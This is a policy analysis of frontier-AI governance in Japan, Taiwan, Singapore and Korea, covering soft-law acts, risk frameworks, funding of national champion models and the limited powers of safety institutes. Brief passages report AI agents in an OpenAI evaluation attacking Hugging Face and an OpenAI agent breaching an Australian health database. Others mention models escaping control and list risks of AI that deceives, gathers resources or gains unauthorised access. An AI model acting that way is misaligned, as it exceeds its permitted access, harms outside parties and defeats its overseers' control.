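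Most of those measures promote AI, and the same article asks companies to create new industries by actively using it. A developer does not have to test a model, report an accident or tell anyone that it has trained a more powerful system. Universities and research institutes only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, so a public laboratory that built a frontier model would have an even weaker duty.

More detailed expectations come from guidelines, which Article 13 requires the government to write in line with international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every other minister, adopted a general set on 19 December 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office says the aim is to encourage businesses and citizens to take voluntary steps.

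Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse or improper methods have violated people's rights, and then gives companies guidance and advice. It can study a new model before anyone comes to harm, but the act gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices or demand its test results. The headquarters may ask a company for help when it considers this "particularly necessary". A company that refused might be breaking its duty to cooperate, but would face no consequence under the act.

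The main threat is publicity, and even that is vague. Article 16 mentions providing information but not naming companies. The government's outline of the act, also on Japanese Law Translation, lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* interprets the act as allowing the government to disclose information publicly.

Japanese officials also have less room to press companies than MITI had in the decades of fast growth. Since 1994 the Administrative Procedure Act has made clear that following administrative guidance is voluntary and forbidden officials from treating anyone worse for refusing. The courts had already set some limits. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a former mayor of Musashino, in Tokyo, whose city had refused water to a property developer that would not follow its building guidelines.

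An official who threatened to hold up an AI company's unrelated permits would therefore have a weak legal basis for doing so. The government is freer to set safety conditions for its own contracts in advance, because a supplier that cannot meet them loses the contract for that reason, not for ignoring advice. This makes government purchasing more useful to Japan than the act's powers.

### Japan's two plans

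Japan's cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office later said the plan concentrated on "Trustworthy AI" and on getting a hesitant country to try the technology. The second plan followed less than seven months later, on 14 July 2026, because AI agents had greatly changed the situation.

In the second plan, the Cabinet Office warns that agents could find weaknesses in computer systems and plan, carry out and revise attacks, all without human help. It also mentions chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, and confusion over who is responsible when an agent does harm. The plan calls for guidelines on the safe development and use of agents, rules for public bodies that introduce them, and a study of who should pay for damage.

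The government plans to have its AI safety institute evaluate the most capable frontier models for threats to national security. But the plan sets no compute threshold, creates no legal category for frontier models, and does not oblige developers to hand over their models for evaluation.

Much of the plan's material on frontier AI is about using it for defence. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, the government wants to use the most capable models to search its own critical systems for weaknesses, and to work more closely with the companies that make these models, most of which are foreign. Officials who need early access to a company's best model to protect the country's networks will find it hard to criticise that company in public.

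The plan also shows that Japan is willing to use penalties for AI. Under a 2026 amendment to the personal data law, companies may pass on personal data without people's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. Developers wanted this exemption, and the government is setting up penalties for those who break its conditions. The government could also attach enforceable conditions to the use of the shared computing facilities that it must expand under Article 12 of the AI Promotion Act, for example by requiring safety tests of any large model trained on them.

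The Cabinet Office has left room for stricter rules. It promises to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, partly because of highly capable frontier AI, and expects to revise the plan about once a year. It also wants more public advice services for people harmed by AI. Those services should bring officials more complaints to investigate, but officials will learn little that way about a model that nearly escaped from a laboratory.

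### Taiwan's law for ministries

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds research, began drafting an AI law in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) says it took over the legislative work in 2025. Legislators passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, the same day Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI plan, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026.

The NSTC and MODA still share the work. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reports that the law makes the NSTC the governing authority for AI. The NSTC staffs a committee under the premier, which has to meet only once a year unless there is an emergency. MODA classifies risks and supplies testing tools. The ministry in charge of each sector then writes the rules, so the health ministry would deal with hospitals and the financial regulator with banks.

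The NSTC is an awkward choice to oversee developers because it has funded a Taiwanese language model, TAIDE. MODA also has an agency that promotes the digital industry. Both bodies therefore have the conflict of interest that sceptics see in Korea's MSIT, though Taiwan so far has less large-scale AI development for them to oversee. The electronics maker Foxconn announced in 2025 that it had adapted an American model in about four weeks with 120 Nvidia H100 chips. That would have taken roughly 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Korea's threshold.

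Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires the government to follow seven principles when it promotes AI: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The security principle calls for protection against threats during both development and use, but no article requires developers to show that they have such protection.

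A few clauses could affect developers indirectly. Under Article 5, an AI product or system that a ministry finds high-risk must carry a clear warning. Article 16 requires ministries to write rules based on risk, and to restrict or ban AI that endangers, for example, people's lives or national security. But they must do this through other laws, and Taiwan has none on frontier models.

Article 17 tells the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses of AI and to set up compensation or insurance. This could matter a great deal to a developer, since the cost of an accident would grow with the harm. But the article exempts research and development until the developer tests its AI in a real environment or offers a product or service.

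The attack on Hugging Face by agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation shows how much depends on the words "real environment". A developer in the same position in Taiwan could argue that it never meant to test anything in the real world, and its victim could reply that the agents acted there regardless. Even if the exemption applied, the victim could still sue under ordinary civil law, because the exemption covers only the special liability rules that the government has yet to write.

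Article 11 says that if laws on AI conflict with other laws, officials should favour new technologies and services as long as the result respects the seven principles. A ministry that interpreted an old law broadly to stop a risky model would have to argue that the safety principle outweighs this preference.

### Taiwan's risk classification

MODA published the first version of its risk classification on 7 July 2026. Tseng and Cheng note in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the classification does not currently bind AI applications outside government and leaves out military AI. Each ministry lists how its sector uses AI, identifies the risks, judges how serious they are and decides what to do about them.

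MODA's framework contains 20 types of risk, including several that worry people about frontier AI. One is AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, acquiring resources by itself or developing new abilities. Another is an agent that gradually drifts from its instructions and gains unauthorised access to systems. MODA's examples of serious harm include a model that helps someone obtain controlled dangerous materials, and agents that trigger each other and cause a chain of service failures.

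Two of Taiwan's rules are stricter than their Korean equivalents. A ministry must judge how dangerous a use is before considering any safeguards, so a developer cannot avoid the high-risk label by promising good safeguards. When nobody can tell whether a use is harmful, MODA advises ministries to monitor it from the start instead of waiting for proof. Korea's presidential committee, by contrast, decided in November to allow new legislation on AI harm only once a danger has become real.

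The options for dealing with risk range from codes of conduct to approval before use, outside audits and outright bans. MODA tells ministries to weigh the disadvantages of not adopting AI, and to put support and guidance first. It suggests ministries could publicly praise companies that adopt codes of conduct or give them priority in government purchasing. That would reward companies for signing a code, which is easier than making a model safe.

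Taiwan's framework is weak on frontier AI because ministries classify uses rather than models. If a Taiwanese company built a general model that was very good at hacking, the health ministry could regulate its use in hospitals and the financial regulator its use in banks, but criminal use would fall outside every ministry's industry. MODA could treat model development as part of the digital industry and write rules for it, but the framework does not require it to.

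Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that developers will have to follow whatever rules ministries later base on the classification. Taiwan's AI Basic Act gives the government two years to bring its rules into line with the act. In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai set January 2028 as the deadline for ministries' regulations and industry guidelines, according to Focus Taiwan. Until then, a developer that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under the act. Afterwards, whether it faces one will depend on its sector.

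### Singapore's frameworks and tests

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government has published a series of Model AI Governance Frameworks, and the latest, from 22 January 2026, deals with agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) describes it as guidance for organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

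The advice is that an organisation should choose suitable tasks for its agents and limit the tools and data they can reach. It should decide which steps, such as payments, need a person's approval, test the agents before using them, and allow them to connect only to services on an approved list. It should also train its staff, partly because people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has worked well for a while.

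These limits would reduce the damage from a badly behaved agent even if its developer had done nothing to make it safer. They have less effect inside the developer's own laboratory. A frontier model developer could apply the same advice to its experiments, but MDDI wrote it mainly for businesses that automate tasks such as customer service. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

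Singapore also gives companies free testing tools. AI Verify (2022) helps them check whether a system's results are fair and robust. Moonshot (2024) tests large language models with standard benchmarks and simulated attacks. Companies run both tools themselves and decide whether to show anyone the results. Neither tool sets a minimum score for release, so a developer whose model does badly can fix it, release it anyway or stop testing.

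*What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes Singapore's approach as a mix of voluntary frameworks and binding rules for single sectors. Companies must register AI medical devices with the health regulator before selling them. A 2024 law bans realistic fake videos of election candidates during campaigns, with fines of up to S$1 million for social media companies that ignore an order to act. The data protection law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a large company's turnover in Singapore. So the government uses penalties where it knows what harm it wants to prevent, and voluntary guidance for AI in general.

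### Singapore's moves in 2026

Singapore's members of parliament have repeatedly asked when the guidance will become law. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, one asked whether the government would require content filters and watermarks. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and pointed to its guidelines. In May the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) answered in writing.

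The government's tone changed in September, when Josephine Teo wrote that AI would eventually need something like civil aviation's safety system, with its thousands of standards and regulations (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She noted that without such assurances, neither passengers nor crew would board a plane.

Teo's comparison is a good argument against relying on voluntary frameworks for long. Governments do not rely on airlines' concern for their reputations to keep passengers safe. They require an aircraft to have a certificate before it carries passengers, and a regulator can ground it. Teo said the safeguards for advanced AI would need more research and testing first. That is fair, because a regulator cannot certify a model without knowing which tests matter. But a government can require developers to report accidents before anyone has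 settled on the right tests.

In October, Singapore's government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Existing guidelines applied to agents in the meantime, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. No one had yet reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent on the systems of Singapore's public agencies. On 4 November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that the government was still working on standards with industry, regulators and other countries.

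Singapore's minister for national security, K Shanmugam, also met the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon at a cybersecurity conference in October. In AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), he said that Singapore and many other countries wanted early warnings, and wanted to know in real time what had happened when an AI system caused an incident. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database earlier in the year.

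Shanmugam said, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies." He could ask them for transparency but had no law that required it. The companies may well agree to warn governments about attacks that will become public anyway. They have less reason to report an experiment that went wrong without outsiders noticing, though such reports would do more to help prevent the next accident.

### What companies have changed under pressure

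Companies have changed AI products after complaints from governments without a fine. It is harder to show that the advice was the reason.

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and users soon made videos of well-known Japanese cartoon characters. At first, copyright owners had to ask OpenAI to keep their characters out. On 3 October Sam Altman promised them finer control, similar to a system that requires their consent first. A week later Minoru Kiuchi, then Japan's minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, raised the possibility of using the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not solve the problem voluntarily.

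Altman had announced the main change before Japan made its request public, and American rights holders were complaining too. Japanese pressure may have helped push OpenAI to keep its promise. But in late October a trade group of Japanese publishers and studios was still demanding that OpenAI stop training on its members' works without permission. OpenAI had changed what Sora would show users, which is much cheaper than changing the training data.

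Grok provides weaker evidence that advice works. Around the start of 2026, users had it make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation. Musk's company X then announced limits on editing pictures of real people. On 16 January the Japanese minister Kimi Onoda said that the Cabinet Office had also asked X for improvements. By then X had already faced governments that could fine or block it, so its new limits are little evidence of what a request from Japan can achieve.

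Concern for reputation alone was enough to restrain a developer in Taiwan in October 2023. Academia Sinica, the national research academy, withdrew a language model within days after users found that it gave Beijing's answers to questions about Taiwan, such as naming 1 October as the national day. The academy depends on public money, the fault was embarrassing, and anyone could see it by typing a question. A model's hidden ability to help with hacking would not embarrass its developer until someone used it.

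A Japanese case from outside AI shows how far official advice can move a company when complying is expensive. Japan's communications ministry gave formal guidance in March and April 2024 to LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line, after hackers reached users' data through the Korean company Naver. The ministry asked LY to improve security and, because Naver was a major indirect shareholder, to review its ownership. LY agreed to separate its systems from Naver's, but reported in July that a change of ownership would be difficult in the short term. The pressure on Naver had also caused a political row in Korea.

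The ministry had more leverage over LY than the Cabinet Office has over an AI developer, because it regulates LY as a telecommunications company. The ministry got the technical changes it requested but not the change of ownership. Asking a developer to delay a frontier model is more like asking for the change of ownership. An American developer could also ask its own government to defend it, as Korean politicians defended Naver.

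Advice seems to work better when the agency giving it can also impose penalties. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in Korea on the advice of the data protection agency, which can fine a company up to 3 percent of its revenue. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. Taiwan barred public bodies from using DeepSeek. The ban protected official data but gave the company little reason to change, since it had almost no Taiwanese government business to lose.

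### How much a contract can buy

An example with invented numbers shows how little a government may gain by threatening to stop buying from a developer. Suppose a foreign frontier developer earns $50 billion a year, 2 percent of it in Japan, and a tenth of its Japanese income comes from the government. Losing every public contract there would cost it $100 million a year, so it would have good reason to spend $10 million on a filter or on a safety report in Japanese. But if delaying a new model by a month would cost it 5 percent of annual revenue, or $2.5 billion, that is 25 times the yearly value of the contracts, and the threat of losing them would be too small to bring about the delay.

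By contrast, a domestic developer that earns half its income from the government could hardly afford to refuse, even without a fine. So purchasing and advice put the most pressure on national champions and the least on the foreign companies that build most frontier models. But the sceptics who doubt that a government would punish its own champions by withholding chips have as much reason to doubt that it would withhold contracts.

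The best argument for Japan's approach is that other governments already impose penalties on the leading developers. A company that writes safety reports to comply with the law in the European Union or California can give the same reports to Tokyo with almost no extra work, because Japan's guidelines follow international norms. Japan can therefore get some of the benefit of foreign fines without imposing its own, as long as the foreign rules last and cover the dangers that Japan cares about. Those rules would not restrain a Japanese developer that sold only at home.

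All three governments could also make the threat of publicity more credible without adding fines. Officials now decide case by case whether to embarrass a company, and may hold back if they need its models or hope it will invest. A law could require each country's safety institute to publish a list of frontier developers every six months, showing which had allowed testing before release and which had refused. Ministers would then not have to decide whether to criticise a company, and banks and hospitals could see which developers had refused, whether to hide something or to avoid a delay. A company that sold little to such customers could still ignore the list.

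## Whether the safety institutes can check national champions

Naming developers that refuse safety tests works only if a capable tester has asked to test them. All four governments have set up bodies to test AI, and all four also pay for AI models of their own. The best evidence of how governments combine the two comes from Korea, where MSIT has decided every few months which developers keep their government chips. MSIT has published how it scored the developers, so we can estimate how much having a safer model helped a team.

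### Korea's model competition

In August 2025 MSIT picked five teams to build Korean foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to give them chips and data, eliminate teams over three rounds and support the last two until the end of 2027. The goal was at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest foreign models, according to Lee Na-yeon's *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (2026).

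MSIT was strict in the first round of the competition. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI on points and Naver for breaking the rule that teams must build their models independently. Naver had taken its model's image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. MSIT dropped Naver even though it is Korea's largest internet company and its former head of AI, Ha Jung-woo, was then the president's senior secretary for AI. LG is still in the competition, and Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research before he became minister in 2025, but outsiders do most of the scoring.

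MSIT then opened a place to new applicants and gave it to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had lost in 2025.

In July Bae told President Lee Jae-myung that each firm was getting 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Seo, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). The firms actually received different amounts. Han (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*, counts 768 B200s for Motif, 512 B200s for LG and 512 older H100s for Upstage. SK Telecom got none because it was renting chips to the government.

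In the third round, which began in September, each of the three remaining teams is due to get about 1,000 B200 chips. Together, the teams will have more than a third of the 8,160 B200s that the government secured the use of in 2025, mostly for universities, research institutes and companies.

Motif's elimination in August caused an argument because its model had scored highest on the Artificial Analysis index, an international benchmark. Seo reports scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif objected, but MSIT rejected the objection on 11 September and said it would give its detailed reasons later. Motif had meanwhile joined the telecoms company KT in a bid for the AI for All service.

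The argument was entirely about whether MSIT had picked the best models. In September, Ha told Ahn that both rounds had shortcomings and that MSIT and the presidential committee would improve the criteria to strengthen Korea's frontier AI capability.

### How much safety counted

Safety did count in the second round, but for very little. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the scoring:

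| Part of the evaluation | Points | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International benchmark index | 25 | Artificial Analysis |
| Korean benchmark in seven fields, one of them safety | 15 | National Information Society Agency (NIA) |
| Technology, results, plans and wider benefits | 35 | Ten outside experts |
| Use by specialists | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups |
| Use by the public | 10 | 185 people |

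The other six fields in the Korean benchmark were mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. MSIT did not publish the weight of each field. If all seven had equal weight, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100. Each point on the international index added about a quarter of a point, so a team that scored zero on safety could have made up the loss with nine more points on the index, less than Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage.

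Safety cannot have separated these four teams by much either. SK Telecom had the highest score on the Korean benchmark, 13.4, and the average was 13.05, so the lowest team must have scored at least 12. The gap between first and last across all seven fields was therefore at most 1.4 points. Ahn reports a gap of five points on the user scores.

NIA, not the AI safety institute, ran this part of the evaluation. NIA is an agency under MSIT whose main job is to spread the use of digital technology. The international index covers office work, coding, science and how often a model invents facts, but not whether a model would help an attacker or evade human control. The experts could have rewarded a good safety plan, but their instructions set aside no points for one.

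In theory, a government can discipline developers through its support, and MSIT did use chips to get what it wanted. After the first round, people asked for closer checks on independence and usefulness, and MSIT raised the points for these from 10 to 15. A team that responded to the scoring would have worked on coding and convenience, and treated safety as one exam subject among many.

The rule that eliminated Naver is a better precedent. It requires every team to meet a minimum standard of independence, whatever its other scores. MSIT could set a safety minimum in the same way, for example by excluding any model that gives real help with a biological weapon. It would need a tester that the teams trusted and a way to keep the questions secret, but its performance tests already need both.

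There was still time for this in the autumn. The third evaluation will end in mid-February 2027, and in October vice minister Ryu Je-myung told Lee Na-yeon that MSIT was still discussing the criteria with the three companies. He wanted them to sign a statement that they had understood the final version. Consulting the companies is fair to them, especially after the dispute over Motif, but it also lets them argue against a test they expect to fail.

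### From chips to shares

MSIT now wants a much larger project. Ryu said officials began to doubt the competition's approach in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview. They consulted companies and experts until mid-June and concluded that the race had changed and the existing project was too small to keep up. In July, Bae told the president that Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000 chips.

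By then the government had spent about 200 billion won ($135 million) on the competition, according to Herald Business's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The new frontier project would get about 4.7 trillion won ($3.2 billion), and private investors would put in a similar amount. MSIT planned to invite applications as soon as the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget in December, and to choose recipients as early as February.

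Ryu thought it unrealistic for Korea to try to match the richest American companies, but said that with this much money it might come close to the best open models from China. Park Jong-jin reports a higher goal, to overtake the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Either outcome would give Korea a far more capable model than it has now, perhaps one that crosses the AI Basic Act's compute threshold.

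The type of funding may matter as much as the amount. MSIT can withhold chips between rounds, but it plans to fund the frontier project by buying shares through a new fund. The legislation for that fund was still being prepared in October. Once a company has been paid for its shares, the state cannot simply decline to renew its support, as it can with chips.

As a shareholder, the state would lose money from a delay as well as being embarrassed by it. If it put in half of the capital, it might own about half of the company. A postponed launch that cut the company's value by 1 trillion won would then cut the value of the state's stake by about 500 billion won. The sceptics assumed that a government promoting AI counts a developer's losses as its own, and as a shareholder it would actually bear some of them.

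Competition between teams might weaken too. MSIT has considered setting up a special-purpose company and asking several firms to work together behind a leading one. This could be a sensible way to pool scarce engineers and chips. But officials could drop Naver and Motif because other teams remained, and they would have no replacement for a single national frontier company.

On the other hand, a large shareholder has powers that a regulator lacks. It can put people on the board, see internal reports and ask for conditions before it invests. For instance, MSIT could pay in instalments and release each one only after the safety institute had tested the latest model. In October MSIT had not decided the criteria, structure or form of the investment, so it could still ask for such conditions. The concerns Ryu stated were about fairness to the two finalists and to companies outside the competition.

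### What the other three governments pay for

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has helped domestic developers pay for computing capacity since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a larger METI plan to provide about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) in five years for a new company to build a very large domestic model. SoftBank was among the expected participants. The sum is about twice what Korea's government intends to invest in its frontier project, and the plan raises the same problem of a single favoured company.

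Taiwan and Singapore have spent far less. Taiwan's TAIDE project began in 2023 with about $7 million and adapted Meta's Llama models for Taiwanese users. The same year, Singapore announced a S$70 million programme to support SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Some later versions build on Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

Models of this kind are unlikely to be more dangerous than the foreign models they start from, but further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. A small institute can check for that by giving both versions the same harmful requests and comparing the answers.

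Singapore's government has a larger financial interest in a foreign laboratory. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, had led its $30 billion funding round with the investment firm Coatue, and that Temasek had also taken part. Returns from GIC and Temasek help pay for public spending, so the government gains when Anthropic grows.

This is a weaker conflict of interest than Korea's would be. Neither fund controls Anthropic, and the ministers who write AI guidance do not manage GIC's investments. Anthropic has also asked for stricter rules than Singapore's. But Singapore's state would share the losses from any measure that seriously held the company back.

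### Who does the testing

Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body under MSIT, with plans to grow to about 30 people. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, came from Seoul Women's University. The AI Basic Act allows the minister to run such an institute and lists its tasks, such as studying risks and developing tests. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to inspect companies and give them orders.

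Kim's institute depends on the ministry that runs the model competition. Its parent, ETRI, also had a direct interest in the result, because it belonged to NC AI's team in the first round. The institute can still give honest advice, but its staff know that a bad report on a Korean model would embarrass the people who decide their budget.

The secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI oversees. Akiko Murakami directs J-AISI, and 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part in its work. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some part-time, compared with about 200 at the British institute, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The government wants to double the institute's staff immediately and eventually reach about 200.

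J-AISI says it struggles to hire because AI experts are scarce and public employers cannot offer them enough. It also says that its partners have different rules on handling information and that several layers of management make quick decisions hard. More money would help it hire, but it might not act much faster with 200 people in the same structure.

Two of the Japanese safety institute's five partners, the National Institute of Informatics and the communications research institute NICT, have built large language models. That gives its testers colleagues who know how developers work, which supporters of combining promotion and safety would want. It also means the institute would sometimes check its partners' models.

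J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) confirms that Japan relies mainly on soft law for AI safety. The institute cannot compel anyone to act. It plans to give technical help when the government investigates misuse under the AI Promotion Act, and to supply information that could help keep high-risk products off the market, though another body would have to block them.

In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. Lam Kwok Yan heads the centre, for which the government had set aside S$50 million when it opened in 2022. Being part of a university gives it some independence from ministers. It has no power over companies, but Singapore has no large private AI developer that would make such power necessary.

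Taiwan's evaluation centre belongs to the part of MODA that promotes the digital industry. It opened in December 2023 and tests products for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and security. Companies submit their products voluntarily. The centre is closer to a product-testing laboratory than to the British institute, which looks for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models.

| Body | Where it sits | Size or funding | Can it compel a test? |
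| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea's AI safety institute | ETRI, under MSIT | About 30 staff planned at opening | No |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Agency overseen by METI | About 30 staff in March 2026 | No |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for its parent centre | No |
| Taiwan's evaluation centre | MODA's digital industry agency | Part of MODA's budget | No |

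Without legal powers, all four institutes need developers to give them access. Korea has signed agreements with the three leading Western laboratories. MSIT signed with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic in June, and the institute itself signed with OpenAI in June. Lee Na-yeon describes plans to share testing methods, try to break AI agents' safeguards and check how models behave in Korean. The agreements are useful, but they do not give the institute a right to examine each new model before its release.

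Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Five months later, the institute wrote that Japan still needed to explore how to work with companies on assessments, and that it would start building a system for testing models developed by others.

A government should find it easier to get access to models it pays for. MSIT could require each Korean team to hand over its model a month before release as a condition of receiving chips. This would not require a new law or negotiation with an American company.

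### Results that the public can see

Korea's institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, a respectable number for a small staff. But in its record of those tests, published in May, it gave only the models' names and what it had tested them for, not the results.

Kakao's Kanana is the only Korean model for which the institute has published a detailed safety assessment, jointly with the Telecommunications Technology Association. Kakao applied to join the model competition in 2025 but was not selected, so the public has seen no such assessment of the national champions in the competition.

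People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that one reason for the secrecy was probably that it would be awkward to show how far Korean models, including those in the competition, lagged behind foreign ones. If so, this is a small example of what the sceptics fear, that a public tester will protect the reputation of the ministry's favourites. But outsiders only suspect this, and testers also keep results private so that companies will cooperate and because some details would help attackers.

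In June the institute published detailed figures for the first time. They came from a joint exercise with Singapore that tested whether AI agents leak data, though the institute identified the models only as A, B and C. Kim has promised that the institute will publish as much as possible from now on unless the company objects.

That exception weakens the promise, because a company with a bad result has the most reason to object. If three of ten developers fail a test and refuse publication, customers see seven good reports and learn nothing about the models they should avoid. Naming the companies that refuse would help here too. MSIT could go further and make publication a condition of its support for the champions.

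Japan's institute has published a lot, mostly guides and tools. It released free testing software in September 2025, along with advice on simulated attacks, data quality, responding to accidents and appointing a chief AI officer. About ten companies help it improve the software. This work can make ordinary AI products safer, and the institute regards encouraging innovation as part of its job. But a company that tests its own model with the software decides for itself what to do about the results.

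### The 224-fold gap

In October 2026 Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, obtained figures from MSIT on how its 2027 budget divides AI spending. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that 6.149 trillion won would go to performance and infrastructure, meaning models, computing and data. That is 224 times the 27.4 billion won (about $18.5 million) for safety and trust, which covers testing, simulated attacks, work on deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

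The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because chips cost far more than evaluators. One project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio falls to about 84. The servers will also last for years, while an evaluator's annual salary buys only one year of work. If the government spread the cost of the servers over five years, the ratio would be about 112.

No one expects testing a model to cost as much as building one. The ratio also leaves out what developers spend on making their own models safe, and any spending by other public bodies on related work such as data protection. The institute could run safety tests on some of the servers if MSIT gave it time on them.

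It may also leave out some spending on promotion. The 4.7 trillion won for the frontier project is due to come from the new fund. If Lee's figures do not include that money, the gap is closer to 400-fold.

The trend is harder to explain away, since safety spending is growing quickly by normal standards but much more slowly than spending on the AI it is supposed to check. MSIT spent nothing under the heading of safety and trust in 2023. In 2024 it spent 36 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety. For 2027 it proposed to increase the performance and infrastructure budget by 116 percent and the safety budget by 36 percent, which implies that the ratio in 2026 was about 141 to 1.

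MSIT's annual safety budget of 27.4 billion won may not be enough for the job. It would cover about four months of chip rental for one team. If an evaluator cost 150 million won a year, including equipment, it would pay for about 180 people, slightly fewer than the British institute has, but leave nothing for deepfakes, ethics or the other work it is meant to fund. The British institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, more than four times MSIT's safety budget.

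Korea could therefore afford a much stronger institute without noticeably slowing its developers. Doubling the safety budget would take less than half of one percent of the money for performance and infrastructure. MSIT has not proposed this, which is better evidence of its priorities than the ratio between the two budgets.

### Whether an institute has held back a model

None of the four bodies has publicly delayed a domestic model or made a developer change one. Naver lost its place in Korea's competition over borrowed components, and Motif lost its place over usability. Academia Sinica withdrew its model because users complained, before Taiwan had an evaluation centre.

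An institute may still have made a difference in private. When its testers report a fault to the developer, the developer may fix it before release without anyone outside knowing. It would be surprising if Korea's institute had tested 42 models without ever prompting an improvement. But a government that wants others to believe in its oversight needs to give an example of such a fix, even if it leaves out the technical details.

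The institutes may also have had few dangerous models to stop. Choi Byung-ho judged in September that no Korean model could yet escape control and do damage, and the models of Taiwan and Singapore are weaker still. An institute that has never stopped a model is therefore not necessarily a weak one. No government has so far had to decide in public what to do when a champion's model fails a test, so the record does not show that these institutes would give way.

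Korea may soon have to check its own champions' models. At the July meeting the government planned to train these models intensively on security data and produce a special model for cybersecurity by the end of 2026. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in Korean networks will also be good at finding them in other networks. Kim's institute already tests models for hacking ability, so it could examine this one before anyone outside the government uses it. MSIT would then have to decide who may use the model and whether to publish the test results, even though it would also be the model's customer.

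## What earlier regulators that also promoted their industry show

None of the four governments has yet had to choose publicly between an AI champion and safety, but their regulators of nuclear power and banking have faced similar choices. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Later that year, Korea removed responsibility for nuclear safety from its science ministry, a predecessor of MSIT. Singapore's central bank still supervises banks and develops the banking industry.

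### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to METI, which in 2010 planned at least 14 new reactors by 2030. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, oversaw NISA and set safety policy, according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*. Staff moved between NISA and the rest of METI, so an inspector who made trouble for a power company might later work with colleagues who were trying to build reactors.

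After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the plant, and described the relationship as regulatory capture.

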